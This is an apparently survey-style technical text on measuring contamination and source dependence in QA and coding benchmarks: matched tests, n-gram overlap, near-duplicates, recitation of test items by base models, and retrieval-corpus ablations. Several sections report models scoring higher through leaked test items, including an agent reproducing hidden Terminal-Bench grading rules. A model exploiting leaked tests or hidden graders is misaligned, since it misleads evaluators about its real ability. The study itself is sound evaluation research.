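| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

Going from BiDAF, a 2016 reading system, to BERT-Large added 15.5 points on SQuAD and 24.6 on the Amazon test. Using the SQuAD gain to predict the Amazon gain would have given too low an estimate.

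Slopes above 1 are partly due to SQuAD scores being closer to the maximum, though. A system at 93 on SQuAD can gain only seven more points, while one at 81 on Amazon can gain nineteen. As a share of the gap to a perfect score, BERT-Large's improvement over BiDAF was larger on SQuAD, where the gap shrank by 68% (from 22.8 points to 7.3), than on Amazon, where it shrank by 56% (from 43.8 to 19.2).

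Miller and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a *probit* scale, which replaces a score *x*, written as a fraction, with Φ⁻¹(*x*), the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so going from 90 to 95 counts for almost three times as much as going from 50 to 55. A straight line fits the Amazon results better on this scale, accounting for 94% of the variation instead of 89%. The slopes all fall below 1, at 0.83 for the new Wikipedia set, 0.89 for the New York Times, 0.84 for Reddit and 0.95 for Amazon. So gains carried over to the new sources on either scale, but the claim that they grew there depends on counting in ordinary points.

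The linear trend across 100 systems does not guarantee that any one improvement on SQuAD will carry over to another source. XLNet beat XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on SQuAD but trailed it by 4 points on Amazon product reviews, and its rank dropped from first to fifth. A developer who chose between the two on SQuAD alone would have picked the model that did worse on the reviews.

### Why Reddit and Amazon were harder

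The researchers mostly failed to explain the drops in score by measurable features of the questions, but their method is worth copying. They sorted SQuAD's questions into types, calculated each system's score on every type, and then predicted its score on a new set from that set's mix of types. In their example, half of SQuAD's answers are noun phrases, on which a system scores 100, and half are places, on which it scores 75, for an overall score of 87.5. If a new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 82.5. If the system's actual score is close to that, the change in mix explains the drop, but a much lower score needs another explanation.

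On Reddit, the mix of answer types predicted a fall of only 2 to 3 points, while the actual fall was 14.0. Grouping questions by how much their structure differed from that of the answer sentence predicted a fall of 1.9 points. The researchers also labeled 192 questions from each set by hand for the kind of reasoning they required. Questions that needed outside knowledge to connect their wording with the passage made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample, but this difference predicted practically none of the fall. Small differences in passage length, in words or sentences, didn't explain it either.

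Workers wrote their questions while reading the passages, so changing the passages also changed the questions. Amazon reviews, for example, led to more answers that were adjective phrases. Miller and colleagues therefore overlook one difference when they attribute the drops in performance purely to the source text, though the rest of the procedure was the same. Their experiment measures the combined effect of unfamiliar text and the questions written about it, which is the right measure for someone who wants to know how a system would do on product reviews. It doesn't show whether the vocabulary, the informal grammar, the topics or something else caused the drops.

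### When several things change at once

Comparing scores on existing datasets takes much less work than writing new ones, and most evidence on transfer between sources comes from such comparisons. The largest early effort was a 2019 competition on machine reading for question answering, or MRQA. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*) converted 18 datasets to one format. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets, and the organizers ranked the systems by average F1 on the other 12.

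The winner, Baidu's D-Net, scored 84.1 on development questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the twelve held-out ones. This 11.6-point difference does not isolate the effect of changing sources. The organizers list Wikipedia as the passage source for four of the held-out sets and three of the training sets. The held-out sets also differ in who wrote the questions, whether the writers could see the passage, and how long the passage is, with average lengths from 25 to 792 words or word pieces.

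D-Net's scores on two of the Wikipedia sets differed by 27.5 points, which shows how much these other differences matter. It scored 89.0 on RelationExtraction, which has passages averaging 30 words or word pieces and questions that a program generated from facts, such as where a person studied. It scored 61.5 on DROP, whose questions often require counting or comparing quantities in a longer paragraph. Its average for all four Wikipedia sets was 73.4, above the 68.2 for sets built from educational material but below the 76.1 for the remaining four.

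To convert the datasets to a common format, the organizers removed the answer options from several that were originally multiple-choice. A question with one correct answer among four options may have several correct answers without them, and the scoring might not accept them all.

NewsQA, one of the MRQA training sets, takes its passages from CNN, but it isn't a matched test for SQuAD because its question writers saw only a headline and summary. Miller and colleagues note that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. On the matched newspaper set they built, people scored within 0.1 points of their SQuAD result. A researcher who used NewsQA to measure the effect of moving from Wikipedia to news would mostly measure the effect of writing questions differently.

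MRQA is better evidence about gains. D-Net beat the organizers' BERT-Large baseline by 7.8 points on the six familiar datasets and by 10.7 on the twelve others, and the teams ranked much the same on both. Fisch and colleagues also trained the baseline a little more on each of six held-out datasets, using that dataset's own development questions, and tested it again. If a little extra training closes the gap, the system can handle the questions, and its original training probably lacked variety. The baseline's average rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one dataset, RelationExtraction, which has a limited number of question types.

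Changing the source is even harder for systems that must search for their own evidence, because the retrieval corpus usually changes too. A fair swap would need two collections of similar size, cut into similar passages, with the evidence for every question present in both. Zhao and colleagues' repair of the 2018 Wikipedia corpus changed scores by 7 to 10 points even though the source was still Wikipedia, so a difference in coverage alone could easily hide an effect of the source or be mistaken for one. Salemi and colleagues reported lower scores on BrowseComp-Plus, but the questions changed along with the corpus, so those scores can't be used to measure dependence on Wikipedia either.

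### The missing evidence on current models

There is little comparable evidence for models released in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has concentrated on leaked questions, altered tasks and harder benchmarks, none of which changes only the source while building the test the same way. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would still lose 14 points between Wikipedia and Reddit, and the old figures are not a sensible estimate of the current drop.

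These results come from systems built to do well on SQuAD and trained mostly on its questions. Current models learn from far more varied text and usually answer reading questions without specialized training, so their scores would probably fall less. Varied training may help, though not always, judging by the 2020 experiment. Miller and colleagues also ran five MRQA systems, which had trained on six question datasets instead of one. The best of them, Apple's Delphi, beat every SQuAD-trained system on Reddit and Amazon. But several of the others were hardly more robust than the SQuAD systems, and all five remained well below people.

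Cost does little to justify the lack of a repeat. At the replication's rates, a worker earned 64 cents for writing questions on a paragraph and 16 cents for answering one question. If every paragraph yielded five questions, a set of 10,000 questions with two extra answers each would cost about $4,500 in wages, before platform fees and the researchers' own time. A more serious obstacle is that a strong current model might score so close to the maximum on short reading passages that a drop would be hard to see. A modern matched test would need harder questions, which would make it more difficult to keep the two sets equal.

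### Fresh questions and altered tasks

Two cheaper designs leave the source alone, so they can catch only adaptation to particular test questions.

One way to build a matched test is to write new questions of the same kind. The best-known example is GSM1k, which is modeled on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They compared the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps a solution took and how large the answers were. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Even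 the models whose scores dropped could solve most of the kinds of problem they had been trained on, so the result was more a correction to their scores than proof that they had only memorized answers.

Those findings describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the need for such a test has grown since. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions with their final answers. It scores 91.21% as normally calculated and 17.21% with every recited question marked wrong, and its real ability at such arithmetic could be almost anywhere in between. A fresh set of equally difficult problems would replace that range with a single score. A fresh test would probably add less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which recited only 0.8% of the questions and scores 84.15% and 83.62% by the same two methods.

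The other design alters existing tasks. MaxxBench (2026) does this with programming tasks from DeepSWE, which the research organization Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects. DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch instead of copying past changes to those projects, so the tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's ordinary training data. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by specifying lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solution and automatic tests to match.

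*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison on 89 tasks that appear in both versions, using the same software to control the models each time. It measured *pass@1*, the share of attempts that succeed, over four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell 15.8 points. The paper suggests that leading models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks.

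But the altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain the similar drops just as well. The drops differ by 2.5 points, or about two of the 89 tasks, which is too few to say that Kimi had adapted to the originals more than DeepSeek had. A model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared would be a good control. If its score also fell by 13 points, that would mean the altered tasks are harder, and if its score didn't change, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

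The specific mistake a model makes on an altered task can be better evidence of leakage than a lower score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, another programming test, in which Kimi K3.1's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the original rule. Extra difficulty might explain why a model fails an altered task, but not why its answer follows a specific rule from the original test.

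### Unequal difficulty

With any of these designs, researchers can mistake a harder test for a weaker system. One example of a harder test is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a new edition of a benchmark in which models make changes to existing software. Cognition, which develops coding agents, deliberately made it harder than version 1.1. The reference solutions touch 67% more files, and the grading is stricter.

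| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models scored lower on the second edition, as expected with harder tasks, but the drops varied widely. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 7.6 points to 21.6, and SWE-2 went from third to last. Someone who assumed the two editions were equally hard might conclude that SWE-2 had overfitted to the first. It may have, or it may be good at small changes and poor at large ones. Differences in how far scores drop can prove that some models overfitted more than others only if the two tests are equally hard.

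People provide the best independent check on whether two sets of questions are equally difficult, but their scores can also fail to show a difference. On a reading test where people score 95, they may score just as well on a passage that takes them twice as long to understand. Recording how long they take, or including people with less practice, would reveal some of these differences. The three people in the SQuAD replication had also designed the study and knew which set they were answering. For a modern test, it would be better to use outsiders who don't know which source is supposed to be difficult. With specialist material such as medical abstracts, a fair comparison also needs people who know both fields about equally well.

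The test sets should match in number of documents as well as number of questions. The new Wikipedia set in the SQuAD replication has about 165 questions per article, while the Reddit and Amazon sets have about five per document. The Wikipedia result is therefore less certain than its 7,938 questions suggest, and the researchers' average margin of error of about 0.6 points on the systems' scores is probably too small.

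New questions also have a short useful life, because developers can train on them once they are published, as they could with the old ones. Keeping the questions private helps, but then outsiders can't check them for errors or confirm that they are as difficult as the originals. Questions about events after a model's training ended avoid some of these problems, but current events are a different subject from settled facts, and questions about them may also differ in difficulty.

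Researchers should match the difficulty of the two question sets using people's answers and features of the text, and settle which questions to keep before running any of the models they want to compare. Adjusting the new set until a familiar model gets the expected score can remove the effect the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a Wikipedia-trained model scores 85 on a Wikipedia test and 74 on new newspaper questions, and the researchers discard newspaper questions it missed until it scores 85 there too. This is reasonable if people also found the discarded questions difficult, but if people answered them easily, the researchers have thrown out the evidence that the model depended on its source.

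## Finding the questions and their source text in the training data

A model that scores lower on a matched test from another source may have seen the original test's questions during training, or only the text they were based on. The drop in score doesn't show which, but researchers can often find out by searching the training data if it is public. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the model writes.

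The simplest check is to look for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. Searching for paraphrases finds more matches but requires human judgment. The strongest evidence is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt, which shows that it learned them in training.

### Matching runs of words

A program splits each test item into overlapping *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and searches for them in the training data. Common phrases cause false matches when *n* is small, but a large *n* can miss a copy in which one word has changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* flagged an item if about 13 consecutive words from it also appeared in GPT-3's training data. For items shorter than that, the whole item had to appear.

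GPT-3's developers then compared its score on the unflagged items with its score on the full test. A lower score on the unflagged items would suggest that leaked questions had raised the full-test score. The check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed when the flagged items were excluded. The developers had planned to delete the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much.

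*Infini-gram mini* uses a sliding scale. The program takes 50-character strings from an item, starting one at each word, and calculates

η = (strings that appear in the corpus) / (all strings taken from the item)

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. In a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, 27.7% were dirty when checked against DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text. Across all benchmarks checked against that collection, about 1% of the dirty items were false positives. These tend to be very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched an unrelated conversation. The search also misses any copy with different capital letters or slightly different wording.

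### When only the passage matches

The audit of GPT-3's training data flagged more than 90% of the items in DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC (a set of question-and-answer dialogues about Wikipedia text). In every match the developers read, the source text was in the training data but the questions and answers were not. An item in a reading test includes its passage, so one copied passage flags all the questions about it. If a web page in the training data reproduced Wikipedia's paragraph on precipitation, the audit would flag "What causes precipitation to fall?" even if nobody had ever posted the question.

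The developers concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information. That rules out a test leak for the test items the developers read, but the model could still have an advantage from having seen the source text. A model that has read that precipitation "falls under gravity" has most of what it needs to answer the question about what makes precipitation fall.

Flagging so many items also left almost no clean ones for comparing scores. When *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeated the check on a later model, only 61 of DROP's 9,536 items were clean. The model's F1 was 33.0 on those 61 and 22.4 overall, although a leak should make the score on clean items lower. But the standard error of a score on 61 items can be as large as 6 points, so the difference means little. In *GLaM* (2021), the same check left one clean item out of 7,354 in QuAC.

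Searching separately for the passage, the question, and the question with its answer is better because it distinguishes source overlap from a test leak. *Infini-gram mini* found that 40.1% of SQuAD was dirty in DCLM-baseline. For reading tests, it searched for the passage, so this figure measures source overlap. The figure was only 2.8% in the Pile, an older collection that includes a copy of English Wikipedia. An exact search probably found so little there because of later edits to the articles and differences in formatting.

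A lower score on unflagged items doesn't prove a leak either. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorize. The developers suspected that the flagged items, some of which workers had copied from web pages, were easier. Running a small model on both groups takes little compute and can check for this.

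Removing matches can create a false sign of contamination. GPT-3's developers searched the training data for two-word runs from the anagram test because its items were short. Many of the matches were palindromes such as "kayak = kayak", and removing these trivial items made the remaining test harder.

### Near-duplicate questions

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that deleting exact copies can leave paraphrases, pieces of solutions and discussions of the questions. The best-known measurement of how much paraphrases matter comes from *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), which compared the training and test questions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (a smaller set of search-engine questions). A search for exact duplicates would have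 found none in any of the three datasets.

The researchers took 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it, or was contained in it. If there were more than 50, it chose those that shared the most words with the test question. Three annotators then marked any that asked the same thing and had the same answer. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100. The method misses a duplicate if the training and test answers are worded differently, so it probably undercounts duplicates slightly.

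About 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training data: 32.5% in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. For example, "Who plays max voice in a goofy movie" also appeared in training with "does" in place of "plays". In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

Lewis and colleagues reported that scores averaged 63 points higher on repeated questions than on questions with neither a duplicate nor a familiar answer in training. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

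| System | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, searching Wikipedia | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG, searching Wikipedia | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying method could not answer anything new, yet it scored 26.7% on the whole test, slightly above BART's 26.5%. But memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Common answers, such as countries and well-known people, are more likely to appear in the training data, which leaves rarer and probably harder answers in the last column.

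These systems are long out of date, and researchers had fine-tuned them on each dataset's training questions. Current chat models usually answer without this fine-tuning. The overlap still matters for search agents that are trained and tested on Natural Questions, such as the one Jin and colleagues built.

In a follow-up, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied what made new questions difficult. They used software to break each question into its question word, verb, named entities and other details. They counted a question as a new combination if all its parts had appeared in training questions but never together. "When is the next scandal episode coming out" was one, because the training questions asked about the next episode of other shows. They counted a question as a new entity if it contained a name that had never appeared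 in the training questions. Four annotators checked the results.

On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 78.9% on repeated questions, 47.7% on questions with new entities and 40.0% on new combinations. T5-11B, which couldn't look up unfamiliar names, scored 81.5%, 12.6% and 17.5% on the same three groups. For both kinds of new question, more than half of T5-11B's answers had appeared in training, which suggests that it often reused the answer to a similar training question. All these questions are still in-source for the systems that search, because an entity absent from the training questions can have its own article in the Wikipedia corpus.

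### Splitting one benchmark by origin

Some benchmarks combine items from several sources, so researchers can compare a model's scores on each source without writing a new test. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, draws on WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and ActivityNet, a collection of video captions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) split HellaSwag by source in *GAPERON* after noticing that the French-English models they were training scored well below others.

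| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow | Difference | WikiHow items found in OLMo-2's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2 | 77.7 | 14.5 | 79.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7 | 72.4 | 12.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 11.0 | 67.8 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 53.3 | 62.3 | 9.0 | 64.0 |
| Gaperon-Young-1.5B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 5.0 | 55.9 |

Gemma leads Gaperon-Young by 14.4 points on HellaSwag's video captions and by 23.9 on its WikiHow questions. If the larger lead comes from training on more WikiHow pages, the combined HellaSwag score overstates how much better Gemma is at choosing continuations in general. But the two halves aren't matched tests, and stronger models may be better at the kind of text WikiHow contains. Godey and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

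An exact search of OLMo-2's public training data found the last sentence of the prompt followed by the correct ending for 19% of the WikiHow items. The last column covers these items. OLMo-2 scored 4.3 points higher on them than on WikiHow items overall. The other models in the table gained 0.5 to 2.1 points on the same items, so the items may be slightly easier, or may be in those models' training data too. Only the remaining 2 to 4 points of OLMo-2's gain look specific to it.

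*Infini-gram mini*, by contrast, reports no dirty HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline, even though OLMo-2's training data draws on the same web collection. Searching for most of an item can find no matches where searching for a single sentence and its ending finds hundreds.

Godey and colleagues also split MMLU by whether each question appeared in OLMo-2's training data. They found 24% of the questions there, compared with 1% for the previous OLMo. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. This gap does not by itself show a leak, because all ten models compared did better on the matched questions, including Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 8.4 points higher. The questions may be easier, or they may have spread so widely online that every developer collected them. Some matches were meaningless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

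Filtering may have contributed to the increase between the two OLMo models. Developers often use a small classifier to keep only the best web pages, and test questions with worked answers look like good educational text. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 web documents and ran several classifiers on them. The classifier used to filter OLMo-2's web data ranked all the MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such items 20 times as common in the training data.

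### Code repositories inside and outside a benchmark

The same kind of comparison works for programming, where the source is a set of code repositories. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked them to name a file that the official fix changed. They repeated the test with other issues from the original SWE-bench, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

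| Issues | Number | Claude 4 Opus | OpenAI o3 | o3, no file path or import in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 73% | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 56% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 56% | 55% | 47% |

These scores come from the paper's charts. Its text gives somewhat different ranges, up to 53% for the other projects and up to 68% for the newer issues. If the charts are right, most of the drop is between old and new issues in the same projects, which suggests that the models knew the particular issues and not just the projects. The text's figures would suggest a larger role for familiarity with the projects.

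The results of a second test were consistent with the charts. The researchers removed the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the official fix. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The figure was 18.2% for newer issues in the same projects and 13.9% for the other projects.

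However, the groups may differ in difficulty. People had checked the Verified issues for quality, so their descriptions may make the right file easier to guess. The number of files in a project also affects how hard it is to find the right one, and Liang and colleagues don't report that number for the other seven projects.

In a third test, the models saw only the code just before each fix and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks. This test had no comparison group, and a good programmer could sometimes guess a short fix.

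In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revisited the question by disguising the repositories. Their software renames files, classes and functions consistently, so "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" throughout. It also reorders definitions, rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does, and rewords the issue.

All four models solved fewer Verified tasks when the tasks were disguised. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell 6.0 points, from 72.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini fell 11.2 points, from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. For the three models on which they tested each change separately, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

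Strange names could make any project harder to understand, so the study needed a control, which MaxxBench's altered tasks lacked. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that people had posted after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve, but it isn't very strong, because a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five issues.

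### Getting a model to recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, tested four public base models, which continue whatever text they receive, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model three to eight solved examples and one test question, and turned off the usual stopping rules so that it kept writing after its answer. A program then compared this extra text with the rest of the test set, ignoring the items already in the input.

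Earlier tests gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the second, but the first half could help it guess. In the continuation test, the input contains no part of the target item. Under the strictest rule, the model has to write the complete question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer in one generated item. Capitalization and spacing can differ, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer doesn't count.

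Some of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's output is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions and kept a misspelling of "example" as "examble". On OpenBookQA, a school science test, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test set completely.

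| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main items recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande items recited | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with recited items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

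The WinoGrande matches are false positives. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can generate the other. DROP may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because many of its questions share a passage that may already be in the input.

The strict rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the exact reference solution. The paper therefore also reports results under looser rules. If reciting the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's adjusted average falls to 60.93 and DeepSeek's to 74.45.

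Even a count of zero doesn't prove the training data was free of benchmark questions, as the paper acknowledges. On MMLU, for example, the researchers limited the output to 256 tokens, enough for only a few questions at a time. Searching public web text can't replace this test. *Infini-gram mini* found no HumanEval items in DCLM-baseline, yet all four models recited some.

Models trained further as chatbots or agents don't usually continue into the next test question, so researchers look for other signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an automatic judge to look for hidden grading rules in what agents wrote while working on Terminal-Bench tasks. The judge found possible cases in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one task, when the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. This is weaker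 evidence than a copied misspelling, because vocal ranges are also standard material in music textbooks.

### Marking recited items wrong

The last row of the table is what the paper calls the Anti-Hack score:

adjusted score = (items answered correctly and not recited) / (all items)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, including 30 that it can recite. Subtracting those 30 gives an adjusted score of 60. Without the leak, the model would presumably still have answered the other 60 correctly, plus anywhere from none to all of the 30. Its score would therefore be between 60 and 90, so the adjusted score is a lower bound.

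This holds only if the test detects every leak. If it detected just 10 of the 30, the adjusted score would be 80. A model that could solve only 15 of the 30 without the leak would have scored 75, which is below the supposed minimum. The bound also assumes that training on the leaked items didn't help with the others, for example by teaching the model the format of the answers.

False positives make the adjusted score too low. The paper says the WinoGrande matches are not evidence of leakage but still counts the matched questions as wrong, which lowers each model's average by about half a point. That is a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point drop.

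Scoring only the questions a model did not recite gives another estimate. ERNIE scored 59.15% on GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science test. The published percentages imply that it answered about 76% of the 155 questions it recited correctly, and 50% of the other 293. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full test, so ERNIE's lead of at least eight points may come entirely from recited questions. Confirming this would require the other models' scores on the same 293 questions. Some of those questions may also have been in ERNIE's training data even though ERNIE did not recite them, since a training file that contains a third of a test probably contains the rest.

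None of these adjustments removes the effect of source overlap. On TriviaQA, the four models recited at most 0.3% of the questions, and the adjustment lowered DeepSeek's score only from 85.97 to 85.72. The models were given no documents, so they must have learned most of those answers in training. Most of the answers have their own Wikipedia articles, and the adjusted score doesn't show how much training on those articles helped.

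## Testing whether the retrieval corpus contains the questions' source

It is easy to test how much a retrieval system depends on having the text behind the questions. Whoever runs the system can delete documents from the corpus, or replace the whole corpus, and compare scores on the same questions. The equivalent test isn't possible on a trained model, because nobody can remove a single Wikipedia article from it.

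### The runs to compare

The first run uses no documents and gives the closed-book score. The second run uses the full corpus, and the gain from retrieval is its score minus the closed-book score.

A third run uses the same corpus without the gold documents. Suppose a system scores 40% closed-book, 70% with the full corpus and 45% once the gold documents are gone. The share of the gain that depends on those documents is

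(full corpus − gold removed) / (full corpus − closed-book) = (70 − 45) / (70 − 40) = 83%

Testers have to remove the documents before the system picks its passages, so that the next-best passages can take their place. Rebuilding a large search index for every variant would take a lot of computation. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, avoided this by retrieving a long list of documents once for each question. They then deleted unwanted documents from the list and gave the model the best of those that remained, which cut the computation by more than a factor of ten. BrowseComp-Plus, the search-agent test with its own corpus, allows the same kind of removal.

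A removal test can go wrong in two ways. The gold document may never have been in the corpus, as many supporting documents were missing from the 2018 Wikipedia copy. The answer may also remain in another document after the gold one is removed. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) estimated how common this second problem is by splitting passages into single facts and looking for each fact elsewhere in the same collection. In a sample of company filings, 63.2% of facts also appeared in another passage, compared with 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for US law and 1.4% for Wikipedia. Each sample had only three to four thousand passages, so the figure for the whole of Wikipedia is probably higher. For company filings, a removal test has to delete every passage that states the answer, including those not labeled as gold.

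A fourth run replaces the corpus with one from another source, ideally on the same subject and of similar size. Researchers should report all four scores separately for each question set, because an average can hide which set the gain came from.

### Where the gain on MIRAGE came from

An average score on the medical benchmark MIRAGE can hide differences between its question sets. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, built it from 7,663 multiple-choice questions in five existing sets. Three sets come from medical examinations, and the other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain research questions that people wrote from the biomedical literature in PubMed. The researchers withheld the text that originally came with the PubMed questions, so a system had to find it. They also kept the answer options out of the search query because real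 users wouldn't have them.

Their main corpus combined PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, and Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4 received 32 passages for each question. The table shows its accuracy, with the last column calculated from the percentages.

| Question set | Origin | Questions | No retrieval | With retrieval | Change in points | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
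| MMLU-Med | Examinations | 1,089 | 89.44 | 87.24 | −2.20 | −24 |
| MedQA-US | US licensing examination | 1,273 | 83.97 | 82.80 | −1.17 | −15 |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance examinations | 4,183 | 69.88 | 66.65 | −3.23 | −135 |
| PubMedQA | PubMed | 500 | 39.60 | 70.60 | +31.00 | +155 |
| BioASQ | PubMed | 618 | 84.30 | 92.56 | +8.26 | +51 |
| Average of the five sets | | | 73.44 | 79.97 | +6.53 | |

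Each set counts for a fifth of the average, so the contributions are easy to separate:

PubMed sets: (31.00 + 8.26) / 5 = +7.85

Examination sets: (−2.20 − 1.17 − 3.23) / 5 = −1.32

The two sets built on PubMed therefore account for more than the whole gain of 6.53 points, and the examination sets lowered the average. The drops on MMLU-Med and MedQA-US are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop on MedMCQA, which has more questions than the other four sets combined, probably is not.

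The weighting also affects the result, because PubMedQA and BioASQ contain 15% of the questions but make up 40% of the average. If every question counts equally, GPT-4's accuracy rises from 74.2% without retrieval to 74.6% with it, or from about 5,685 correct answers to about 5,717.

GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, did gain on the examinations, by 2.57 points on MMLU-Med, 1.57 on MedQA-US and 2.79 on MedMCQA. Retrieval can evidently help with examination questions, at least when the model has more to learn from the passages. But GPT-3.5's average rose by 10.9 points, and 9.5 of those came from the two PubMed sets.

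A small gain from retrieval doesn't rule out source overlap, because the model may have learned the source in training. PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on biomedical papers, scored 55.8% on PubMedQA without retrieval and 56.0% with it. Its score without retrieval was far above GPT-4's. PMC-LLaMA may have had little left to learn from PubMed, or it may have been poor at using the retrieved passages.

### Swapping the corpus

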